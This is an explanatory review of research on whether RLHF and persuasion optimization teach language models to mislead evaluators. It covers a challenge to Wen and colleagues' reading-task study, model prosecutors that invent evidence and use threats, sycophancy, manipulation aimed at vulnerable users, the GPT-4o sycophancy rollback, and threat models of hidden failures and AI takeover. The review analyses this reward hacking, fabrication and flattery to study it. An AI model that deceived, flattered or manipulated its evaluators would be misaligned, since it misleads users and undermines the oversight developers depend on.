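Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) published their challenge, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on the ICLR blog track. They had planned to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback, and began by rerunning the training for the reading task with the general score. As in the original experiment, the training score rose while accuracy fell slightly.

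But in each run, about 98% of their trained model's answers were the same letter, either A or B. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B in 88.5% of cases, which Chandna and colleagues say Wen's team had not known. If the right answers are evenly divided between A and B, a model that always gives the same letter will be right half the time, whatever argument it writes.

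Chandna and colleagues looked for the cause in the code and found that it cut every story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Some shortening was unavoidable because Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens at once, but the limit in the code was 8.5 times smaller.

To estimate how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o each full story and its shortened version, and asked whether the shortened one was enough to determine the right answer. It judged 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples insufficient. These are one model's judgements, though GPT-4o answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly when it had the full story. To count as sufficient, a shortened text also had to settle the answer unambiguously, so some of the rejected texts may have contained useful hints.

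The reward models had even less information. During training they received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they couldn't distinguish accurate quotations from invented ones. They could only reward an argument for how plausible it sounded to a reader without the text.

Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper doesn't mention these conditions. They are right about the shortened stories, but an appendix table in the original paper does list the inputs to the task-specific reward model without the story. Readers could easily take that omission for shorthand, because the table also leaves the story out of the inputs to the model under training, even though that model received the beginning of the story.

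The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off roughly 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have favoured dense code, which evaluators find hard to read. They would be somewhat surprised, though, if these limits explained most of the effect in programming.

### The retest

Chandna and colleagues then retrained a model on the reading task with the general score, making three changes. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model that can process 128,000 tokens. They also rewrote the prompts to make the model reason before answering and to give the reward model the argument with accurate quotations marked as verified.

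Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training. The training score also rose, so this time the score and true quality improved together. The training curve in an appendix shows accuracy rising from 36% to 70%. Its lower start may be because many early replies ran out of space before they reached an answer.

A single run like this can't show which change made the difference. Chandna and colleagues therefore did another run with the new model and prompts, but they shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model.

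| Model and prompts | Story | Accuracy after training | Score up and accuracy down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Shortened, and withheld from the reward model | About 50% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Shortened, and withheld from the reward model | Not much above chance | No |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Complete for both | 72% | No |

The full stories made the difference between chance and 72%. But the reward hacking had already disappeared while the stories were short, so the missing text alone can't explain why. The new model or the new prompts must have contributed, but Chandna and colleagues didn't test those separately. Each run took about three days on eight expensive processors, and they had a small academic budget.

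This result conflicts with their summary's claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the simulated part of the original study. Their better argument, made elsewhere in the post, is that the effect may not apply to other models if changing the model removes it, and that small steps toward realism may be enough to prevent it if changing the prompt removes it.

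The disappearance also depends on their definition of reward hacking, which requires accuracy to fall while the score rises. In the original human study, correctness with the general score fell by only 1.8 points, well within the sampling error for 250 questions. Wen and colleagues had claimed that approval rose without an improvement in correctness, which doesn't require correctness to fall. In the run with the new model and short stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. If the score rose, that run fits the original claim about as well as it fits the challenge, and only human evaluators could judge whether the arguments had become more convincing.

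### The original authors' reply

Chandna and colleagues discussed their findings with Wen and colleagues, but the two groups did not agree. The forum version of Chandna and colleagues' post includes the reply from Wen and colleagues, who defended their setup on three grounds.

They said that popular reinforcement learning software commonly truncates inputs. They accepted that the leading AI companies can probably afford to train on long texts, but thought many other companies might still have this problem.

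The researchers said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. Earlier experiments on supervising AI had also used judges who couldn't read the whole text.

They said that the experiment's design included the flaws in the reward but not the deception of people. They hadn't told the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that if using any exploitable reward counted as intending misbehaviour, then using ordinary preference models or automatic measures of summary quality would count too. They called intentionality a spectrum and stood by their description of the result as unintended. They also described the work as a model organism, a term AI researchers borrow from biology for a system built to exhibit a failure so that they can study it.

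The point about time is partly right. An evaluator with three minutes can't read 3,700 words, and annotators often judge claims about documents they haven't read. But that evaluator can still look up a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. The judges in one of the earlier experiments also had a tool that showed them which quotations were genuine, and in some versions a second debater attacked the first one's argument. The task-specific reward model had also learned from people who worked without a time limit, so it is odd to defend its lack of information by saying that it imitates hurried judges.

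The point about truncation is weaker. A developer who found that truncation had removed the answers from most of the training questions would fix it, even if software that shortens long inputs is common. The paper's main claim was about standard practice, and a reader would not have expected it to include reading-comprehension questions with most of the passage missing.

Both sides gave the argument about intention more space than it deserves. Even if the experiment's conditions were not meant to produce convincing wrong answers, they could still be too unusual for the results to show much about the systems people use.

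### How much the missing text explains

Suppose that 13.6% of the shortened stories contained enough information, the share GPT-4o found in the validation set. A model that answered all of those correctly and guessed on the rest would have an accuracy of

0.136 + 0.864 × ½ = 0.568

In the reading task, the starting model was already right about 52% of the time. Even a perfect training method could have added only about 5 points, unless the model picked up hints from the partial text or the wording of the options. The finding that correctness didn't improve on this task therefore carries little weight.

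Yet correctness did improve in the control. If the control used the same shortened stories, as it probably did, then the remaining text and the options held some usable information, and the approval-based scores failed to make the model use it. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the flat accuracy in the main experiment. But the control doesn't show that the main experiment was realistic, since hints could improve accuracy slightly even if the task were mostly impossible.

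The rise in the false positive rate is a separate matter because it concerns only wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not test it, since they did not rerun the human study, and they retested only one of the three settings. They argue that a model has to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people, so removing the first problem should remove the second. This is plausible for the average effect. But a reward model that scores better answers higher can still score a convincing wrong answer above an unconvincing one. In their best run, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those were.

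Even a bad result in the retest might leave people better off. Suppose the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment with the general score. Wrong answers would be harder to spot, but they would fall from 51% to 28% of all answers. The share of answers that were both wrong and approved would therefore fall from about 24% (0.51 × 0.467) to about 20% (0.28 × 0.702), so a trusting reader would accept slightly fewer errors than before.

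The challenge is weaker in programming, where most problem descriptions were complete and the score came from running the program. In the control run, which was scored on all the tests instead of two easy ones, correctness improved without a similar rise in false positives. If the control had the same length limits, as seems likely, the difference between the two runs would come from the score.

The programming score has a different drawback as evidence about RLHF. No human preference went into it directly, although Wen and colleagues successfully built it to resemble how their evaluators checked programs. The result supports the conclusion that training against a few simple tests can produce programs that satisfy people who rely on similar tests, without making the programs correct more often. This matters for developers who train coding models against such tests, whether or not they call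 their method RLHF.

### What the experiment still supports

The challenge does not cast doubt on the human verdicts. People with the story in front of them and money at stake accepted more wrong answers from the trained models than from the starting ones. In the reading task, the model learned its arguments against a scorer with no access to the story, and those arguments still persuaded people who had it. This is an observed case of the kind Cannell found missing in 2022, at least for a model trained with a scorer that couldn't check its claims.

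Both that condition and the retest fit the general theory of evaluators who see only part of what happened. In the retest, truthful answers began to earn high reward once the reward model had access to the story, alongside two other changes, a stronger model and a check on quotations. On this reading, the two experiments support the same mechanism, and the disagreement is over how often ordinary training resembles the first one.

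The reading results can no longer be used to estimate how much standard RLHF leads models to mislead people. The increases of about 24 points in the false positive rate came from small models that usually lacked the information to answer, trained with reward models that always lacked the information to judge. Competent developers try to avoid both conditions when the source text is available, but they can't always avoid the second, because some answers concern facts that no annotator has the time or knowledge to check. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they consider the risk plausible for future models. They object that this experiment provides little evidence of how large the effect is under standard RLHF.

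A better test would keep the model and prompts fixed and separately vary whether the model and the reward model are given the story. People would then judge the wrong answers from all four versions. No such study seems to have appeared since the challenge, and apparently no one has repeated the original human evaluation.

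## Other evidence on optimizing for approval and persuasion

Evidence of the effect outside Wen and colleagues' study has to come from different kinds of experiment, most of which optimized something other than approval of an answer. Some rewarded a model for changing a listener's mind, and others for pleasing the user it was talking to.

These targets leave more room for falsehood. Someone judging answers to a reading question is at least trying to reward the correct answer. A model that argues for an assigned position earns the same reward whether the position is true or false, so accuracy helps only if accurate claims are more persuasive. Training for persuasion will therefore probably do more damage than ordinary RLHF.

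### Training a model to win convictions

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained language models to act as prosecutors in cases from the 1674–1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In each game, the prosecutor gets a numbered list of evidence and sends three messages to a juror. After each message, the juror gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor can choose which evidence to present, but anything not on the list counts as invented, so fabrication is easy to measure.

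The prosecutors were the language models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the juror was a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. A "neutral" juror started with a 50% belief in guilt, while a "stubborn" one started at 10% and was instructed to demand overwhelming proof. The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final belief minus its starting belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The reward did not depend on whether the prosecutor's claims were true or whether the defendant was guilty.

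After 100 training steps, the average shift in the stubborn juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. A juror that starts at 0.1 can move by at most 0.9, so both prosecutors were close to the maximum. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%, counted from a list of 11 that includes threats and misrepresenting real evidence.

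Training against a more sceptical juror increased fabrication. The smaller prosecutor invented evidence in 73% of games after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one. Suspicion could encourage honest reports in the CUDA example, but this juror had no way to recognize honesty, and its demand for stronger evidence mainly rewarded fabrication.

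The juror's instructions also made it easy to fool. They said that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that any evidence it revealed was true. The juror couldn't discover that this was wrong because it couldn't see the list. Wei and colleagues also used the same Qwen3.5 model as an auditor with access to the list, and it found the fabrications. The auditor differed from the juror only in its information and instructions.

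People might have been harder to fool. One trained prosecutor cited a surveillance video from a pub, although the archive ends in 1913. The inventions also became cruder during training. When Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor models the evidence list and asked whether invented claims were true, any given version of a model recognized inventions from later in training more reliably than earlier ones. Wen and colleagues found the reverse with their human evaluators, who had more trouble spotting a model's errors after the model was trained. The courtroom experiment is therefore good evidence that a persuasion reward can greatly increase lying to an evaluator who can't check, but weak evidence that the lies become more convincing to people.

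A model may also be easier to sway in conversation than when it compares answers. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight language models answer multiple-choice questions, then confronted them with another model's conflicting answer. The models accepted the other answer more often when a user raised it as an objection than when they judged both answers side by side. They also gave way more often when the objection included reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. The juror in the Old Bailey games heard from only one side, in successive messages, which probably makes bad arguments harder to resist.

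### How much the remedies cost

Some of the fabrication may have been error rather than deliberate deception. The prosecutors accepted some of their own inventions as true, more often when asked in the middle of the trial. Their ability to recognize inventions also declined with training. Wei and colleagues added training that raised detection to nearly perfect accuracy, but the number of misaligned strategies per game stayed almost the same.

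Instructions alone were also not enough. A prompt that defined 31 permitted and 11 forbidden strategies reduced misaligned strategies at first, as did training on examples of honest persuasion, but both effects faded as the models continued to train for belief shift. In some outputs, the model's reasoning stated which strategies were forbidden, but its argument still used them.

Changing the reward produced the best results. The auditor checked each game, and the program subtracted 0.3 from the reward for every misaligned strategy the auditor found. Three such strategies could cancel the reward for the largest possible shift, 0.9. Combined with the detailed prompt and 614 honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini, the penalty reduced misaligned strategies by 72.1% for the smaller model and 60.5% for the larger one.

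The penalty also made the models less persuasive. With the full combination, training improved the belief shift by 31.0% and 48.5%, compared with about 76% and 132% when belief shift was the only target. The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion, so false evidence was harder to fix.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the auditor that measured it also supplied the penalty, so the prosecutors may have partly learned to avoid detection. Doctoral students in computer science agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts, but they reviewed only 30 games and were shown the verdicts they were checking. None of those games came from the prosecutors trained only on belief shift, which fabricated the most.

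### Selecting replies that change people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measures the reactions of real people. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

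To optimize persuasion, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. This is best-of-*N* selection, which searches for a high score without changing the chatbot.

For two open Llama models, selection increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The tradeoff therefore appeared with people too, but it was far milder than in the courtroom games. For models that companies had already trained extensively, selection increased persuasion by only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar.

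Changing the prompt made more difference to accuracy. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies tested, raising the average effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points. But with this prompt, only 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

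The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't see how OpenAI had changed the training, so this comparison doesn't show whether optimizing for approval caused these differences.

The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from false claims. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, its inaccurate claims increased by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, more inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. More likely, persuasive models make more claims and become less accurate as they do.

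Under the most persuasive conditions, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. A listener therefore heard about 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7. Whether the listener ends up better informed depends on which claims they remember and believe.

Selecting training examples by people's reactions doesn't always reduce accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 percentage points, while persuasion didn't change significantly. Some of the conversations came from stronger models, and imitating those may have made the Llama models more accurate.

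These accuracy figures come from GPT-4o with web search. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, which is good enough for comparing large groups of claims but leaves some doubt about a difference of only 2 points.

### Whether listeners can tell

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against skilled people in a later set of experiments, analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information but didn't train them for the task, so the results can't show what optimization does to a model. However, they show which errors a reward based on people's reactions would fail to discourage.

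The opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI changed people's views by 4.6 points more than they did. AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

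The limit also reduced checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These are correlations between group averages, so they don't prove that adding a false claim to a conversation would make it more persuasive.

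Listeners could hardly tell whether what they heard was true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Participants had come to discuss a policy rather than to check facts, and they might have caught more errors if asked to look for them.

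This is strong evidence from human listeners of a gap between how good a claim seems and how good it is. Training a model on these listeners' reactions would reward it for making many claims but do little to keep them accurate. It wouldn't necessarily favour false claims over true ones, because the two were about equally persuasive. Some of the AI systems were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate.

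In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, while professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. AI's political effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

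### Rewards for agreeing with the user

A user may also approve of a wrong answer because it was their own idea. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is mistaken. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on human preferences increases sycophancy.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in a share *a* of its replies and corrects it in the rest. Under the best distribution with a KL penalty, training multiplies the relative weight of each reply by exp(*r*/β). Let *M*₁ be the average multiplier for replies that agree and *M*₀ the average for replies that correct. Training then changes the share of agreeing replies by

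*a*(1 − *a*)(*M*₁ − *M*₀) / [*aM*₁ + (1 − *a*)*M*₀]

Sycophancy therefore rises if *M*₁ is greater than *M*₀ and falls if it is smaller. The factor *a*(1 − *a*) means that a model which almost always corrects the user changes little under moderate optimization. (In Shapira and colleagues' notation, β is the inverse of the penalty weight used here.)

A reward that favours correction on average can still increase sycophancy if a few agreeing replies get very high scores. In an invented example, the starting model agrees 20% of the time, and every correction scores 0. Of the agreeing replies, 90% score −1, but 10% are so warm and well written that they score 2, so agreement scores −0.7 on average. With a strong penalty for departing from the starting model (β = 2), training reduces agreement from 20% to about 17%. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.5), training raises agreement to about 58%, because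 it can concentrate more on the few replies with the highest scores.

The same sensitivity to extremes applies to the people whose choices train the reward model. Suppose that they prefer an agreeing reply to nine out of ten corrections, but only 60% of the time, and that they prefer the tenth correction to the agreeing reply 99% of the time. The average log-odds in favour of agreement are

0.9 × log(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × log(0.01/0.99) ≈ −0.09

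On average, the learned reward is slightly higher for correction than for agreement, because a few excellent corrections in the training data can outweigh a widespread but mild preference for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor replies that agree with a user's mistake or replies that correct it. They took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the prompts.

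They then tested best-of-*N* selection. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on prompts where agreement scored higher, but reduced it and made the model more accurate where correction scored higher. Correction had the higher average score on most prompts, yet a model trained with PPO was still more sycophantic overall than its starting model. The experiment measured only what the models wrote, not how many users would have kept their false beliefs.

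Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its starting rate, and they prove that this departs as little as possible from ordinary RLHF. They did not test this version, which requires a program that detects agreement and a way to know which of the users' beliefs are false. Where developers already know which beliefs are false, they could reward correct answers directly. Training against an imperfect detector could also lead to replies that agree in ways the detector misses.

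### Training on users' own ratings

Shapira and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because that person shares any mistake in the prompt. Chatbot companies collect such ratings when users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already studied this risk with simulated users. Training reliably produced manipulation and deception in their settings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

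This would be hard for a developer to notice. Even if every conversation with a vulnerable user contained manipulation, someone reading 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none. The users' ratings wouldn't help, because the manipulated users would be among the most satisfied. But the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, so the experiment shows that training can find such a weakness but doesn't measure how many real people have it.

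On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

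Most of the checks before release missed the problem. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and in a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. The company gave more weight to the favourable user data and released the update.

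Ordinary users soon noticed that ChatGPT agreed with them even on topics where they expected some pushback, according to MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the model's previous version on Monday, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

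The update passed evaluation, but within days it was an obvious failure. One reason may be that a user rating a single reply sees only a pleasant answer, and the model's habit of praising everything becomes visible when people compare many conversations. The quick withdrawal supports the premise that developers correct the failures people see. But people noticed this fairly crude flattery only once the model was in public use, and a subtler change might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

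The case is weaker evidence about wrong answers. OpenAI gave no accuracy figures and called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and reported no test that separated their effects.

### Experts and the overall pattern

None of these studies asked mathematicians to judge wrong proofs or engineers to judge wrong programs. Shapira and colleagues note that sycophancy also occurs in theorem proving, where it can lead to confident errors that people have to find. Wen and colleagues' programming task comes closest to testing expert judgement, but its evaluators were students with little time. OpenAI's testers had more experience and time, and some sensed a problem without identifying it as sycophancy. It remains an open question how often specialists miss errors when they have enough time to check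 the work.

Across the studies, optimization reduced accuracy when the reward didn't distinguish true claims from false ones, or favoured agreement with a mistake. Accuracy improved when the reward favoured correct answers, as in the retest of Wen and colleagues' reading task.

| Study | Target of optimization | Whose reactions | Measure of accuracy | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Juror's belief in guilt | A language model's | Invented evidence | Belief shift up from 0.49 and 0.37 to 0.86; inventions up from about 1 to more than 6 per game |
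| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Predicted change in belief | People's | Fact-checks of claims | For Llama models, persuasion up 2.32 points and accurate claims down 2.22 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | None (instructions only) | People's | Fact-checks of claims | AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points; listeners hardly noticed inaccuracy |
| Shapira and colleagues | Scores from public reward models | None collected | Agreement with false beliefs | Reward favoured agreement on 30–40% of prompts; sycophancy rose there and fell on the rest |
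| Williams and Carroll | User feedback | Simulated users' | None (looked for manipulation and deception) | Models targeted vulnerable users even when they were only 2% of the total |
| OpenAI | Several rewards, including user ratings | ChatGPT users' | No published figures | Sycophantic update passed most checks; withdrawal began three days after full release |

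## Why undetected failures are thought more dangerous, and the objections

An evaluator who approves a wrong answer or a faulty program usually causes a small loss. Anyone arguing that such failures are the central danger has to explain how a small loss leads to a disaster and why a visible failure is less likely to lead to one.

### Engineering without warning signs

Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and change it until it works. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) argued that if this is enough to align AI, people will probably survive, because companies already fix the faults they can see. Disaster is therefore more likely where engineers can't see the problem or can't try again.

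Alignment writers already had two explanations of how that could happen. AI might improve so suddenly that the first design has to be right, or a system might behave well during testing to deceive its developers. Wentworth wanted simpler explanations that would apply even to weak systems.

His main example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They can do this by fixing bugs or by making the software fail without reporting errors. Over time, the customers' experience gets worse while the dashboard looks better. The developers don't have to conspire for this to happen, because the bonuses go to anyone whose code happens to report fewer errors.

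Wentworth thought RLHF worked the same way, removing the problems that raters see and favouring behaviour whose problems they overlook, as with the robot hand that appeared to hold the ball. He called RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it was the only alignment method he knew that made problems less visible. He also thought a company would probably notice some warning signs, train the model until they disappeared, and wrongly conclude that it had fixed the underlying problem.

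This is the selection effect that raised the false positive rate in the five-category example. Here, a mistaken approval also deprives developers of information, because they use people's verdicts to decide what to fix next.

Some of Wentworth's other examples don't involve training on approval. Someone asks a language model for a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works and publishes the plans, without thinking to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. A medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder and sees only a strange ritual. If one adviser told him that the powder would explode and another that it gave visions of distant places, he wouldn't know enough to tell which was right. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm took decades of widespread use to show. These examples are evidence that hidden problems can be serious, but not that RLHF produces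 more of them.

### Steering by measures that come apart

Paul Christiano, who had worked on the robot hand, described a slower failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works, because they can count the votes. If they want to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the society he wants, trial and error helps much less, because they can't quickly measure whether he decided well.

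Christiano gave other pairs of this kind, such as reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and making people feel certain versus increasing what they know. The first goal in each pair can be measured and is already easier to pursue. He expected machine learning to widen the difference, because it can search enormous numbers of strategies for those that do well on anything developers can measure.

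Companies might then raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces might raise people's reported sense of security by hiding their own failures. Voters and officials would notice some of this and improve the measures. But as the economy became more complex, they would need automated systems for this too, and developers would train those systems on further measures. Christiano thought people might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they would be getting richer and experts would have reasonable arguments on both sides. Meanwhile, human reasoning would lose its influence over where society was heading, which he called "going out with a whimper".

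In the notation used for RLHF, the public's sense of security is the verdict *h* and actual safety is *q*. If a police force optimizes *h* directly, its score will match the verdict, so better polling won't reveal a gap between *h* and *q*.

One reader asked why ease of measurement should matter more than other weaknesses of machine learning, such as its need for a lot of data or its trouble with cause and effect. The reply was that those would probably disappear as the technology improved. Readers disagreed about how bad Christiano's world would be. One imagined people living very well but having no say in the long-term future, while the half-dozen or so people he had asked all pictured a world worse than today's. Christiano expected people's absolute wealth to rise, but worried about their shrinking share of influence.

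### From a misled evaluator to a catastrophe

Neither account implies that every mistaken approval leads toward disaster. An error that has passed evaluation must still meet four conditions:

1. It persists, because later checks, complaints and retraining don't remove it.
2. It matters greatly, because the output controls something important or informs a major decision.
3. It spreads or grows, through copies of the system or through other work that relies on it.
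4. People find it too late to reverse the damage.

The last condition compares two times. Let *t*_d be the time when people have found the error and are ready to act, and *t*_r the time after which they can no longer undo its effects. The damage is permanent if *t*_d is later than *t*_r. A convincing error delays *t*_d but does not directly affect *t*_r, which depends on how quickly the system acts and how much people rely on it.

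Leaded petrol met the first three conditions. It spread across the world and harmed a great many people, but governments could still ban it once the evidence was clear. In an interview on AXRP (2021), Christiano described how people could lose that option with AI. If they delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other workforce to replace them, and the AIs would be powerful enough to stop people from reversing the change.

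Multiplying invented probabilities shows why both sides of the debate can seem right. Suppose that half of all undetected errors persist, 1 in 100 of those matters greatly, 1 in 5 of those spreads, and people find 1 in 10 of those too late. The chance that any one error meets all four conditions is

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. Someone who examined a few hundred such errors would conclude that they are harmless. But among 10,000 independent errors, the chance that at least one goes all the way is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and real errors are not independent.

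The most detailed recent version of the argument concerns AI systems that do alignment research. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people judge whether the next is safe to deploy. The assessment focuses on whether the next agent is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden aim. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and argue that the assessment could still be confident and wrong.

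In this plan, all four conditions are easier to meet. An error persists because no direct test of alignment exists, so researchers have to rely on proxies such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. It matters because developers use the assessment to decide whether to deploy a powerful system. It spreads because that system then helps assess its successor. The harm itself might be the first clear evidence of the error.

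Bowkis and colleagues also show how an assessment can be wrong even when each piece of evidence is sound. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of clearing an unsafe model. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five clear it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose the tests share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and every test clears the model if the assumption is false. Each test can still have a 10% chance of error overall, but the chance that all five are wrong rises to slightly above 5%, about 5,000 times higher. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, and a reviewer who checks the five reports one at a time will find nothing wrong with any of them.

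### Detection as a matter of degree

A critic of *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* called its argument invalid because it allowed only two cases, one in which iterative design works and one in which it fails. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others. If iterative design can work to varying degrees, and people survive as long as it works well enough, then RLHF might make it work well enough. The critic thought RLHF would help unless developers overused it.

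The five-category example gives a way to weigh the two effects. Training reduced unconvincing errors from 40% of answers to about 8.7%, but raised convincing errors from 10% to about 21.7%. If a convincing error does *k* times as much harm as an unconvincing one, then the harm from 100 answers changes from

40 + 10*k* to 8.7 + 21.7*k*

Training therefore reduces the harm if *k* is below about 2.7 and increases it if *k* is higher. The value might be below that for a trivia app, but it is probably far above it for medical advice, since patients will ignore nonsense but may follow a plausible wrong dose.

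Wentworth's reply was mostly about where researchers should spend their effort. He said companies already collect examples of bad behaviour and train models to avoid them, because customers complain. Extra research on RLHF would therefore change the outcome only if this ordinary effort fell slightly short, which he thought unlikely. The critic saw many possibilities between easy success and complete failure. RLHF might succeed only after years of research into methods such as debate, or it might fail but expose problems early enough for researchers to find a better method.

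Even if Wentworth is right about near misses, that doesn't show RLHF hides more problems than it fixes. He did say he was nearly certain that iterative design would fail for very advanced AI, and cited Christiano's essay as a main reason. The critic found this odd, since Christiano considered the problem much less likely to be fatal.

Another commenter suggested that the worry is better stated in terms of the number of attempts. Iterative design usually finds a solution eventually, but developers may get only a limited number of attempts before a failure they can't reverse. If each attempt has a chance *p* of fixing the problem, the chance of fixing it within *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

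| Chance of a fix per attempt | Within 3 attempts | Within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 99% |
| 10% | 27% | 88% |

If hidden errors halve each attempt's chance of producing a fix, developers with 20 attempts lose little, while those with only three lose almost half their chance of success. Wentworth accepted this commenter's correction. It makes his argument more modest, because RLHF can be dangerous without breaking the loop completely, but how dangerous it is depends on how many attempts developers get. The effective number of attempts may also shrink as models improve, because the problem changes somewhat.

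### Ordinary errors that reality exposes

People live with many undetected flaws. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a later post, Wentworth wrote that if he thoroughly researched any object in his house, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, he would usually find that it was worse than it should be in ways he hadn't noticed. Manufacturers have no reason to fix flaws that buyers don't see. He expected people who delegate alignment research to AI to be just as bad at noticing flaws in the work they receive.

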